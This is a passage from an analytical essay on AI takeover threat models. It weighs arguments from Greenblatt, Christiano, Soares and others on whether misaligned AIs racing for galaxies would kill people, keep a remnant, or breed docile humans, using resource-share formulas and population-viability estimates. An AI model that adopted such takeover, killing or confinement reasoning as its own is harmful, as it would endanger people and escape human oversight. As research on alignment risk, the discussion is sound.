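These figures come from dividing the pause by the doubling time and halving the AI's relative size that many times. In a war, an AI with half its rival's industry might lose everything. If two AIs race for unclaimed galaxies with equally fast probes and one launches three days after the other, the earlier probes will reach every galaxy first, and the AI that waited may get nothing.

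An AI at war might also need land, power stations or materials that people depend on. It could take these even if it cared about people in the share-based way, because keeping people alive would now require much more than a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt says slight care fails in such a race for resources if the AIs can't coordinate and protecting people would take up a substantial share of any one AI's resources.

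The AIs would all do better if they agreed to slow down together. Without an agreement, the AI that cares least about people sets the pace for all of them. Suppose one AI holds a tenth of all resources and would give up a billionth of its holdings to save people. It could offer the others one part in ten billion of the total, at least six times the one part in 60 to 80 billion they would lose by waiting a month. A single AI that cared slightly could therefore compensate the others for slowing down, provided the AIs could check that none of them was cheating.

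Cooperation among AIs would not by itself protect people. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that AIs could agree to divide the universe and the gains from dismantling the biosphere, and leave humans out of the negotiations. Another compared AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered the peoples they encountered. A third questioned whether AIs would cooperate more easily with each other than with humans.

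Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage, which would make any conflict short. If so, the winner would soon be free to spare people, though Soares doubts it would want to.

A critic commenting on Greenblatt's notes used the same possibility to argue against him. The critic could imagine a takeover without mass killing only if one AI pulled so far ahead, so quickly, that humans never threatened it, and Greenblatt considers such sudden leaps unlikely. Greenblatt also thinks that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. If ten AIs each had an independent one-in-ten chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit is 65 per cent. Greenblatt guesses that takeover itself would kill about a quarter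 of people on average, if industrial expansion did not cause extinction.

### Whether competition would remove slight care

Competition might also change what AIs want. In a forum discussion of whether AIs would be slightly kind, one participant imagined a large and varied population of AIs that build further AIs. Those best at seizing resources, and at building successors that are also good at it, would become more common. After many generations, the surviving AIs would have the preferences that had helped their ancestors compete, which would probably not include concern for humans. The participant thought slight care could survive if the AIs learned to cooperate early enough, or if one got far enough ahead of the rest.

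Greenblatt replied that an AI which mainly wants long-run power can do whatever it takes to keep that power. It can compete as hard as any rival and still care a little about humans, so selection would not remove that preference. Another participant cited Christiano's argument that devoting a millionth of one's resources to humans is too small a handicap to matter.

An AI's industry would have to double about 44 times to grow from the power that human industry uses today to the whole output of the Sun. An AI that gave up a millionth of its growth throughout that time would end up only 0.003 per cent smaller than a rival that gave up nothing, which would hardly affect which of them survived. A month's pause is a much greater handicap, as the table shows, so competition would select against stopping to rescue people far more strongly than against spending a little on them.

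The participant who had raised the problem answered that it depends on how patient the early AIs are. An AI that plans carefully for the distant future can postpone acting on its other preferences until it is safe. But the first AIs may be as short-sighted and inconsistent as humans, and competition among them would then select for preferences that happen to favour growth. Another commenter thought selection might not be needed, because an AI could deliberately become ruthless to win.

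In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge uses plankton to question whether competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that offers much the same conditions everywhere, yet natural selection has produced enormous diversity rather than a single super-plankton. A varied population of AIs might likewise include some that cared about humans, but those AIs would need enough power to protect people from the others.

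Greenblatt conceded that saving people could take enormous resources during an all-out race. If the AIs were about to boil the oceans, saving humanity would require building huge shelters in a hurry, and an AI that cared at the level of a millionth or a billionth might not be able to spare the resources. He is fairly optimistic that the AIs would learn to coordinate before that point. If they didn't, an AI could still care slightly throughout the race and let nearly everyone die, because it could not spare the resources to save them until the race was over. In the meantime, it might be able to shelter a few thousand people or store some brain scans, which would slow it down far less than rescuing eight billion.

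## How a weak preference turns into resources spent, or does not

An AI that had defeated its enemies and settled with its rivals would have enough resources to protect everyone still alive. It would do so only if it cared about them and if that care led it to give something up. Christiano and Soares argued about both conditions in 2023, and much of the later debate builds on that exchange.

### Christiano's argument from human kindness

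Christiano argues from humans, the only intelligent minds we can observe. Humans kill cows for their own benefit, but he thinks they would not do so for an arbitrarily small gain, because they care a little about what the cows want. He estimates that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. Yet he takes Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He finds it hard to justify such confidence that AIs will care a million times less than humans do.

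His figure for humans looks like a safe estimate. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of that is about $100 million. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals alone spends more than that. If humanity spent only a trillionth on all other species, the total would be about $100 a year.

But humans also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. One participant in a later discussion pointed out that people put far more resources into using animals than into protecting them, so a weak preference for kindness can exist alongside much stronger harmful ones. Another doubted that people are reliably kind even to other humans, since their kindness often doesn't extend beyond their own group. An AI that inherited the human range of attitudes might be as kind as the Buddha or as cruel as Stalin.

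In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, answers the point about farming. He argues that farmed animals suffer because they are useful to people, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so nothing to gain by mistreating them. Christiano's argument covers only AIs with no strong reason to harm people, so he sets aside those that are spiteful or have other preferences that conflict with human survival.

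Yudkowsky explains human kindness as the product of many accidents. For example, people had to trade favours, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano counts about ten such factors and draws the opposite conclusion. Other minds would probably lack kindness if it came from a single rare accident, but if ten separate influences each added a little, other minds would probably have influences of their own, and the totals would tend to average out. Two obvious influences on AIs are that developers train them to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind.

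Christiano also thinks a mind with many untidy preferences is more likely to include a kind one. Suppose an AI has a million equally strong preferences, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the right kind of care. If the chances are independent, the AI has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one such preference, and it would spend a millionth of its resources on each one it has. That is a big assumption, because a single training process produces all the preferences and could leave kindness out of every one.

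Christiano found one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were fairly stupid, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept shaping them as they became smarter, whereas developers do keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable. He replied that this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training. He could accept a chance of about 50 per cent, or somewhat less, that an AI would be kind, but he thought a figure near zero was ridiculous.

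### Three forms of slight care

Even if Christiano is right that an AI would care a little about people, his argument doesn't settle what the AI would do, because that depends on how it weighs them against everything else it wants.

With share-based care, an AI that has resources R and spends x of them on humans might try to maximise

(1 − ε)·ln(R − x) + ε·ln(x)

Here ε is the weight it puts on humans, perhaps a billionth. The logarithm means that each doubling of resources is worth the same to the AI, however much it already has. It does best when moving a little more to humans would gain exactly as much as it loses elsewhere:

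ε ÷ x = (1 − ε) ÷ (R − x), which gives x = εR

The AI therefore always spends the fraction ε on humans.

Keeping people alive is more like a yes-or-no decision than a choice of how much to spend, because the AI either slows down for long enough or doesn't. Suppose sparing people takes a fraction f of its resources, and their survival adds ε to its total satisfaction. With logarithmic returns to resources, losing a small fraction f reduces its satisfaction by about f, so it spares people if f is smaller than ε.

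With comparison-based care, every extra unit of resources is worth the same amount v to the AI, and people's survival is worth a fixed amount H. If sparing people takes a fraction f of the AI's total resources R, it spares them only if H is greater than v·f·R, the value of what it would give up. This condition is harder to meet for an AI with more resources, because the same fraction of a larger total is a larger amount.

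An AI could also follow a rule against killing people who already exist, and satisfy its other preferences as far as the rule allowed. A person who refuses to murder a neighbour for $1,000 usually also refuses for $1 million, and an AI with a rule of this kind would not kill people to gain a few more galaxies. In practice, a very large gain might still lead it to break the rule, but the size of the gain would matter much less than it would without the rule.

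| Form of care | The AI spares people if | If ten times as many galaxies were within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Share-based | f is less than ε | It decides the same way |
| Comparison-based | H is greater than v·f·R | People must be worth ten times as much to it |
| A rule against killing | It has any way to do so | It almost certainly decides the same way |

How much the AI cares also matters. An AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to people could easily accept a month's delay, which would take one part in 60 to 80 billion of those resources, but one that devoted a trillionth could accept only about two days. Christiano similarly thinks that people might survive only as stored brain-states if the AI cares at the level of a trillionth, but that they would not have to die if it cares at the level of a billionth.

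### Weighing lives against stars

A reader who commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* tried to put numbers on slight care. In this example, each person the AI kills counts as −1, each star it uses for its own purposes as +1,000, and each star it gives to humans as +10. The reader reasoned that killing everyone would count as −8 billion, which is much worse than losing the Solar System but tiny compared with all the stars the AI could reach. The reader concluded that the AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, but would give them only what they needed to stay alive and plausibly happy.

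The numbers actually lead to the opposite result. Eight billion lives are worth

8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8,000,000 stars

to this AI, and a galaxy like ours has about 100 billion. If sparing people caused a delay that put one such galaxy out of reach, the loss would count 12,500 times as much as everyone's death, and the AI would kill them all. The reader compared the deaths with everything the AI could reach, but the AI would compare them with what it would lose by waiting.

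This AI would not wait long. Ord estimates that three galaxies a year move out of reach. If each has 100 billion stars, that is about 9,500 stars a second, so the AI would lose 8 million stars, its value for everyone alive, in 14 minutes. For a month's delay to be worthwhile, each death would have to count about −3,000, so the AI would have to value one person at more than three stars. Even keeping people only as uploads would take too much. Greenblatt guesses that it would take a trillionth of the AI's resources, which is about two billion stars, or 250 times the value this AI places on everyone.

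Yet the same AI would give up the Sun forever to save 1,001 people, as long as doing so caused no delay. Its care isn't negligible by ordinary standards, but it is too weak to outweigh the galaxies that would recede out of reach during a delay.

The example gives no reason for setting a star at 1,000 rather than 0.1, and the answer changes with the ratio. Nobody knows how an AI would compare a star with a person, or whether it would count every star equally.

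### Peaches, apples and very rich AIs

The critic who compared humans to apples in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought Greenblatt was wrong to infer that an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend a small percentage of its resources on them. Someone who much prefers peaches might still buy apples for variety. But if apples were only the critic's tenth-favourite fruit, the critic might be happy to rotate among the top five and never buy an apple. The critic thought that small preferences have no effect by default, and that an AI's motivations would need some extra feature for such preferences to affect what it does.

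The critic added that a preference strong enough to settle a single snap decision could still be overridden during a long plan. If protecting the Earth took many separate steps, the AI could switch at any of them to something it wanted more. For example, if it had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to the plan at each of 100 steps, it would finish only about once in 38,000 attempts. This would be a serious problem for an AI that reconsidered everything at every step, though an AI that could commit itself to a plan would avoid it.

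Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming a taste for variety or diminishing returns. He meant caring enough to still spend a small fraction of your resources "even if you learn that you are extremely rich". He called the attitude to apples a slight preference, and agreed that the vastness of space could outweigh it. He also conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans, who merely happened to be using some of the matter first. But humans often care about other things, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

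Greenblatt's definition rebuts the charge of bad reasoning, but an AI still might not care in this way. The critic thought share-based care described humans well, as well as minds that work like a parliament in which each faction controls part of the budget. He or she thought it described AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for high scores, poorly. Another commenter compared share-based care to scope insensitivity, the human habit of valuing 200,000 birds hardly more than 2,000. This commenter thought a superintelligence was particularly unlikely to have it, because applying it generally would damage many of the AI's other abilities. Greenblatt replied that an advanced AI might well not value resources in strict proportion to their quantity, even if its preferences were otherwise very inhuman.

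The formula for share-based care gives another reason for doubt, because logarithmic returns make an AI cautious. Suppose an AI already has a secure millionth of all resources, and would keep only 10⁻²⁰ of them if it tried to take over and failed. With logarithmic returns, it would need about a 70 per cent chance of success to try. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would try if its chance were slightly better than one in a million. AIs that gamble on a takeover are therefore more likely to be the kind that would sacrifice humanity for a galaxy. This doesn't apply if a takeover is almost certain to succeed, or if the AI divides its budget among competing preferences for some other reason.

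Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from their book's supplement. People can get enough oxygen, but many would go on improving the world as long as they saw easy ways to do it. Someone with both desires never has enough overall. Likewise, an AI with many limited preferences and one unlimited preference would always want more. That would give it a reason to take the last galaxy, but not necessarily to refuse people a billionth of its resources. The AI in the share-based formula also always wants more, and it still spends some of its resources on people.

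*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* describes an AI that wants to treat humans well out of a strange sense of symmetry. Even if the AI ranked humans very highly, it would probably find something else that satisfied that sense better. The paper compares humans to cows, which people would keep in much smaller numbers if they could make milk and meat some other way. The argument works against comparison-based care, in which only the top-ranked option gets resources. An AI that gave humans a fixed share of its resources wouldn't need to think they were the best use of that share.

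### Many small preferences and one budget

Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted share-based care for the sake of argument, but suggested that the AI might have an almost endless number of other preferences about as strong as its preference for humans. The fraction left for people could then be too small to make up for even a few weeks' delay.

If an AI's preferences were all equally strong and each had its own share of resources, the AI could have about 60 billion of them and the share for humans would still cover a month's delay, but it would not with a trillion. The objection therefore holds only if the AI has an extraordinary number of preferences or many that are much stronger than its care for people.

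Some of those preferences might concern the Earth. The critic who compared humans to apples asked why an AI that acted on small motivations would act on the one we want. The critic suggested it might instead use the planet to maximise economic growth, law-abiding behaviour or beauty, and kill everyone in the process. Greenblatt replied that an AI could do something destructive with the Earth and still keep humans alive elsewhere with very few resources. Another reader pointed out that if the AI cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people, it would have to save whole ecosystems, which would be far harder than sheltering humans.

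A weak preference can also fail because nobody gets round to acting on it, which Greenblatt lists as one way slight care could be insufficient. Human organisations almost never do a good job of very small tasks unrelated to their main work, even when the tasks need few resources, because somebody still has to notice and organise them. Greenblatt thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to handle such tasks, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

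A participant in another discussion expected that an AI would normally neglect humans. They argued that planning around humans would complicate the AI's calculations at every level, and that just working out how much sunlight to leave them might take more computing than humans were worth to it. This seems exaggerated for an AI that could put people in one place and plan everything else without them. The argument is stronger for the early stages, when people and their cities are still in the way.

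Greenblatt has become somewhat less optimistic since he wrote his notes. He later guessed a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. That share would be enough for a delay of six to eight months.

### Helping people in ways they would not want

Even if an AI set aside resources for humans, it could use those resources in ways they would hate. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about what existing weak agents want. Soares called this "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" suggested too much. He agreed that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to people's preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought most kinds of pseudokindness would go wrong.

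He doubted that even humans have the kind of preference Christiano described. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would also rather teach the aliens about friendship than simply give them what they wanted. An AI with a budget for humans might similarly prefer to spend it on something close to helping them.

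The result might barely involve people. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes observed that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet. The reader who proposed the example with the stars expected that if some concern for humans ended up in an AI's goals, it would nearly always produce crude simulated humans who constantly praised the AI's work.

An AI that sincerely tried to give people what they want would still have to decide what that meant. Soares asked whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let it grow up. He also worried about giving people power before they had the wisdom to use it, since many teenagers would permanently commit to foolish philosophies if they could. One standard is what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, but Soares saw no reason for an AI to choose that standard over the others.

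Soares and Yudkowsky give more examples in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. They distinguish between an AI that gives a small weight to the full set of human values and an AI that has picked up a few human-like drives. Only the first would be sure to produce a small but good future for people, and they think the second is much easier to create by accident.

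Christiano replied that people who want to help others usually consult them, and try something else if the others strongly dislike a plan. He granted that some utilitarians might impose a future that most people considered as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual. Ordinary respect for humans' independence would be enough for an AI to notice that they objected to being killed. It would not need to work out what they would want after ideal reflection.

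Soares answered that people's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Another participant suggested that a helper who was unsure could leave the weaker creatures alone. That would avoid most of the harm Soares described, as long as leaving people alone included leaving them a place to live.

By the end, Soares and Greenblatt had moved slightly closer. Soares found it more plausible than before that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it liked, rather than kill them. He now gave at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the way minds form commonly produces a preference about existing creatures. But many ways of warping humans would count as death under Greenblatt's definition.

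### Whether the care would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different doubt. He thought an AI about as capable as a human might plausibly care about existing beings, though he considered even this unlikely. As the AI became far more intelligent, he thought it would revise the ideas behind that care, including what counts as a preference, an agent or a human. It might conclude that kindness doesn't require treating creatures specially just because they already exist, when it could create others that deserved kindness more.

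Habryka compared this to losing belief in gods. People who cared about the spirits they believed made their crops grow might be shocked that their descendants do nothing for those spirits. The descendants stopped because they no longer think the spirits exist, not because they became cruel. An AI might come to see human preferences in the same way. Habryka expected his own views to change unpredictably if he reflected for long enough, and thought it more likely than not that he would stop giving special consideration to beings alive today.

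Christiano thought this amounted to a prediction about humans, and one that most people would find hard to believe. He did not expect long reflection to make humanity give up 99 per cent of its kindness towards existing creatures. Greenblatt agreed. He could imagine later choosing to end his own life so that something better could use the resources, but only because he already accepts that possibility. He expected that he would still want to keep alive anyone who objected to dying. He also thought that many agents would make binding promises before they finished reflecting, so their earlier preferences would still count.

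Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness would guide its own development to avoid becoming something that horrified it. Habryka replied that the process might never horrify the AI, because each change would seem to it like an improvement and only humans would find the result terrible. The outcome then depends on whether the AI protects its kindness before it starts revising its concept of kindness. An AI that had promised not to kill anyone might keep the promise even after it stopped seeing the point, as people sometimes do.

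### Respect for boundaries

Nesov thinks Soares and Christiano were wrong to frame the problem in terms of preferences. An AI that thinks about preferences will look for ways to satisfy them better, and each improvement is another chance to interfere. Nesov starts instead from strict non-intervention. The AI would set aside some resources for people and their surroundings, let that small world run by itself, and then work out which outside influences it could allow without corrupting what was inside.

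In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he describes non-coercion as something a superintelligence could aim for. People would keep their place because they were already there, even if the AI could think of a better use for it. He thinks the likely result is permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive and live well on a tiny share of the universe but never control the rest. He compares the necessary level of care to how humans might feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want to let it die out if they could save it safely, using a trivial amount of resources.

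The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a rule of this kind from a preference about how the universe should look. An imaginary AI called Clippy wants only to turn everything into paperclips, and a strict utilitarian wants to fill the universe with pleasure. Both would replace existing people, because people are an inefficient way to produce either paperclips or pleasure. Carlsmith thinks nice people behave differently because they treat another creature's wish to live as a reason not to kill it. If nice people came across peaceful aliens who spent all their resources on paperclips, they would mostly leave the aliens alone, even if the paperclips seemed pointless. They might still compete with the aliens for empty galaxies.

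Carlsmith is describing human ethics and doesn't predict that AIs will share it. Humans also make exceptions. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined a planet whose inhabitants wanted to build a machine that would turn them all into paperclips, including their children, who could grow up to want something else. The commenter expected many humans to demand violent intervention. An AI that thought human civilisation was similarly harmful to its members might cross the boundary for the same reason.

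One reader of Nesov's post called the balance he describes very fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less and would get real power if it valued them slightly more. This is a fair description of comparison-based care, which changes abruptly once something else becomes more valuable. The balance is much less fragile with share-based care. An AI that cared just enough to accept a month's delay could care tens of millions of times more and still give people only about a thousandth of its resources.

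A rule might also be easier to get roughly right than a complete set of values. In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that motives to reject certain actions can tolerate more errors than motives to bring about a certain future. If an AI pursues a slightly wrong vision of the future as far as it can, little of value may remain. But a slightly odd rule against harming people only has to be right in the situations the AI meets. He compares this to image-recognition software, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no human would make.

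But Carlsmith is discussing rules that stop an AI from taking over. After a misaligned takeover, any such rule has already failed. An AI that still had a rule against killing would have to be willing to seize the world but not to kill the people in it. That is possible, since some human coup leaders have avoided bloodshed, but the takeover is evidence that the AI doesn't respect human boundaries in general. The AI might also treat killing in a war as self-defence, which most human rules against killing allow.

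Carlsmith also acknowledges the problem that an AI might keep to a rule but find the nearest way around it. A rule against killing might not cover deaths that the AI considers a side effect, such as those caused by its factories overheating the planet. Even if the rule covered those deaths, the AI could shelter everyone now alive, persuade them not to have children, and have the Solar System to itself in little more than a century.

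## Why the survivors might be few

People who hold the remnant view expect an AI to keep some people alive and let the rest die. This differs from an AI that shelters everyone but persuades them not to have children, which would still spare every person now alive. The remnant view requires a reason why the AI would find the ten-thousandth person worth saving but not the ten-millionth. That reason could lie in how the burden of keeping people alive grows with their number, or in what the AI values about humans.

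### Fixed costs and costs per person

Suppose an AI keeps N people alive. As a fraction of everything the AI could ever have, this costs

F + cN

Here F is what the AI gives up whether it keeps one person or eight billion, and c is what it gives up for each additional person. Delaying expansion so that the Earth stays habitable is part of F, because the oceans have to stay just as cool for one village as for all of humanity. Food, air and a place in a shelter are part of c.

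An AI that is willing to spend a budget B can keep

N = (B − F) ÷ c

people, up to the number alive, and nobody if F is larger than B. Suppose keeping everyone costs a billionth of the AI's resources, but the AI will spend only a trillionth. If the whole cost is per person, the AI can keep a thousandth of humanity, or 8 million people. If the whole cost is fixed, it keeps nobody. Even a small fixed part has the same result. If just 0.1 per cent of the billionth were fixed, it would use up the AI's budget before the AI had saved anyone.

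A shortage of resources therefore leaves a remnant only if the budget is larger than F and smaller than the amount needed to keep everyone. Suppose the budget could be anything from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³ of the AI's resources, with each factor of ten equally likely. If 90 per cent of the billionth needed to keep everyone is fixed, the AI keeps some people but not all about 0.4 per cent of the time. If only 0.1 per cent is fixed, this rises to 25 per cent. The AI keeps everyone half the time in both cases, so lowering the fixed share leaves a remnant only where nobody would otherwise have survived.

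For a patient AI, the main drawback of keeping humans alive is the delay at the start. In a reply under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt calls the later upkeep negligible. He thinks that after the first few decades, giving humans an entire star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all galactic resources.

The delay needed to keep the Earth habitable is almost the same however many people live there, so an AI that spares people by doing this will probably spare everyone or no one. With shelters, the delay depends more on how many people the AI has to move. If it could move everyone in a month, each person would add a third of a millisecond. An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources could wait about two days, long enough to move about 500 million people. It would stop at 10,000 only if it refused to wait more than about three seconds, which would mean it was willing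 to give up only about a 50,000th as much. These figures leave out the time needed to organise the move, part of which would be the same for any number of people. But they suggest that an AI short of resources would be more likely to leave millions of survivors than a few thousand.

The amount of material needed per person also depends on how well the AI wants people to live. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compares designs for huge spacecraft in which people would live for centuries on the way to another star. One design, with the population density of a suburb, has a mass of about 100 tonnes per person, excluding fuel. Another, whose interior is mostly water, has a mass of nearly nine million tonnes per person. The material needed to house eight billion people in the first design would house only about 90,000 in the second. An AI with a strict limit on material and high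 standards for its humans might therefore keep very few of them. However, housing everyone in the second design would take only about a thousandth of the Moon's mass, so a patient AI would more likely run short of time than material.

### What the AI values about humans

If every life counts equally and the AI has a fixed budget for humans, it will keep as many people as the budget allows. Without a fixed budget, an AI that values lives equally will again keep either everyone or no one. An AI with comparison-based care would weigh each person against the best other use of the same resources. If the first person is worth more than c, so is every other person, and the AI keeps everyone as long as the total also covers F.

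An AI that values the existence of humans, rather than each human, behaves very differently. One simple way to represent its preference is

V = H × (1 − e^(−N/2,000))

where V is the value of having N humans and H is the most that humans could ever be worth to it. The first 2,000 people provide 63 per cent of that value, and the first 10,000 provide more than 99 per cent. If the AI adds people until the next one is worth less than c, making H a million times larger leads it to keep only about 28,000 more people. Nearly everyone dies under this preference even if the AI cares about humanity a great deal.

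One forum writer argues that an AI could conserve humanity by keeping only a small remnant, just as a few thousand three-toed sloths are enough to conserve their species. The same writer thinks an AI might keep a few thousand humans in case it later found a use for them. It could house them in an orbiting habitat and cut off the life support or release sedatives if they caused trouble. Other forum writers suggest that an AI might want humans to study or to look after its machines. These uses would also need relatively few people, though an AI that only wanted to study humans might need only brain scans.

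If the AI respects the wishes of people who already exist, keeping only a small population alive would be an almost complete failure. Keeping 10,000 people would leave more than 99.999 per cent of humanity dead against their will. It would also go against the wishes of most survivors, who would have wanted their families and friends to live. An AI that could not spare the resources to shelter everyone would do better to offer uploads to people who would accept them.

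The table assumes that there are no fixed costs.

| What the AI values | If it can afford to keep everyone | If it can afford a thousandth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each life equally | It keeps everyone | It keeps about 8 million people |
| The existence of humans | It keeps thousands or tens of thousands | It keeps about the same number |
| The wishes of existing people | It keeps everyone who wants to live | It keeps as many as it can, perhaps mostly as uploads |

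### How few people could sustain themselves

An AI that wanted only to keep the species going would have to decide how many people that takes. Researchers' estimates for starships, whose passengers could have children only with one another for centuries, range from 98 to 44,000 people.

The lowest figure comes from *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018), which simulated a 6,300-year journey to the planet Proxima Centauri b. For each year, the program calculated who had died, paired men and women at random, and determined which couples had a child. It allowed births only to people between 32 and 40, prevented relatives from having children together, and stopped new pregnancies when the ship was 90 per cent full. In year 2500 of the voyage, a disaster killed 30 per cent of those on board. About half of the simulated voyages succeeded when they started with 50 people, 94 to 98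 per cent with 68, and all with 98.

Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (the random change in how common each gene is). The result also depends heavily on controlling births. When they fixed the average at two children per woman and allowed births only between the ages of 35 and 40, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years.

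Marin told Euronews (2018) that 98 survivors of a catastrophe on Earth could also carry enough genetic diversity to rebuild the species. The anthropologist Cameron Smith objected that a genetic minimum leaves out real-world concerns. Smith's *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) had proposed 14,000 to 44,000 founders, with 40,000 as a safe choice, so that the population would stay healthy for five generations despite at least one severe catastrophe. In Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014), he calls the popular figure of 150 a misunderstanding because bands of that size always interbred with their neighbours.

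Smith and Marin later worked with Hein on *World ships*, which recommends habitats of about 1,000 people, with several travelling together. They accept that a few hundred people or even fewer could be enough genetically, but they consider such a population precarious until it has grown. In one simulation they describe, a village that started with 1,000 people collapsed after a catastrophe left too few potential partners of the right age. They attribute much of the disagreement to the researchers' different aims. Marin wanted the smallest crew a ship could carry, while Smith expected disasters that a lone ship could not escape. An AI keeping humans near the Earth could repair their habitat, treat their diseases and step in if births fell, so the lower estimates might be closer to what it would need.

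Conservation biologists use a rule based on effective population size, which is the size of an ideal, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. A population with an effective size of Nₑ loses a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of its variation each generation. After 100 generations, it would keep about 37 per cent of its variation with an effective size of 50, and about 90 per cent with an effective size of 500.

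The traditional rule calls for an effective population size of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. According to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees, later researchers doubled both numbers, but *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, notes that others still consider the old ones sufficient. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites evidence that the effective size is typically about a tenth of the actual number of animals. At that ratio, the long-term rule would require 5,000 people, or 10,000 under the doubled version.

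Closely managed populations can survive at smaller effective sizes. Hardly any livestock breeds meet the stricter long-term standard, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*, which puts the Swedish Mountain breed's effective size at around 130. An AI that looked after humans would have at least as much control over them as a farmer has over cattle.

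Stored genomes would lower the number further. A large founding population is needed partly to carry genetic variation, which frozen embryos or digital sequences could carry instead. The Tech Interactive's *What is the minimum number of individuals it would take to maintain* (2005) gives a figure of about 160 founders and says some genetic engineering could reduce it to about 80. With a full store of genomes, an AI might need only enough people to bear and raise the first children, or only enough to raise them if it had artificial wombs. The complete genomes of 40,000 people would take up about 60 terabytes, less than Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate for a record of the connections in one brain.

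The difference between these estimates would matter little to people alive today. If the AI picked survivors at random, a person's chance of surviving would be about one in 80 million if it kept 98 people and one in 180,000 if it kept 44,000.

### Humans chosen or bred to suit the AI

But the AI might not pick at random. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would edit any humans it preserved. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that it might let humanity grow and change but steer the changes towards its own strange tastes. Habryka expects that an AI which still cared about something human-like would prefer an idealised version. He speculates that an AI built from a language model might favour minds much better than ours at producing internet text.

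An AI that kept only a small population could get much of what it wanted without editing anyone. Suppose it wanted docile humans, and docility followed a bell curve. If it kept the 10,000 most docile of eight billion people, each would be at least 4.7 standard deviations above the average. If half the variation in docility were heritable, their children would average only about 2.5 standard deviations above today's average, but the typical child would still be more docile than about 99 per cent of people now alive. If the AI then let only the most docile fifth of each generation have children, the average would rise by more than half a standard deviation per generation. After about five generations, the average person would be more docile than the founders had been.

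The smallest viable populations would also need the most control. Marin and Beluffi's 98 people survive only if someone decides when they may have children and forbids relatives from having children together. Marin and Beluffi mention that laboratories can maintain an animal colony almost indefinitely with 25 carefully matched breeding pairs, or with half as many if they rotate mates in a fixed order. They consider this rotation morally questionable for humans, but an AI might not share that concern.

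By Greenblatt's definitions, editing someone's personality against their will could count as killing them, but selective breeding would not. The founders could live out their lives unchanged, and their descendants would still be human. So humanity would have avoided extinction, even if the founders would have been horrified by what their descendants became.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that even well-meaning advanced beings might treat humans more like trees than dogs, and that those who wanted to help might put humans in a "pretty nice zoo" that also served other purposes. Another forum participant was more hopeful, arguing that a competent, caring zookeeper would want to learn what its animals need, and that language models have already been trained on many books about what makes people happy. This is a good reason to think an AI would know how to treat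 humans well, but it is less reassuring about what the AI would want. Just as dog breeders who know what makes dogs happy may still prefer them with short legs, an AI that understands humans may still prefer them changed in some way.

### Why an AI might not stop at a few thousand

The main argument against an AI keeping only a few humans alive comes from Greenblatt's estimates of the resources needed. If an AI has already decided to keep some humans alive, keeping the rest alive might take only a little more. This argument is most convincing when the main thing the AI gives up doesn't depend on how many people it keeps alive. For example, an AI that has slowed its expansion to keep the Earth habitable for 10,000 people has already done nearly everything that the other eight billion need.

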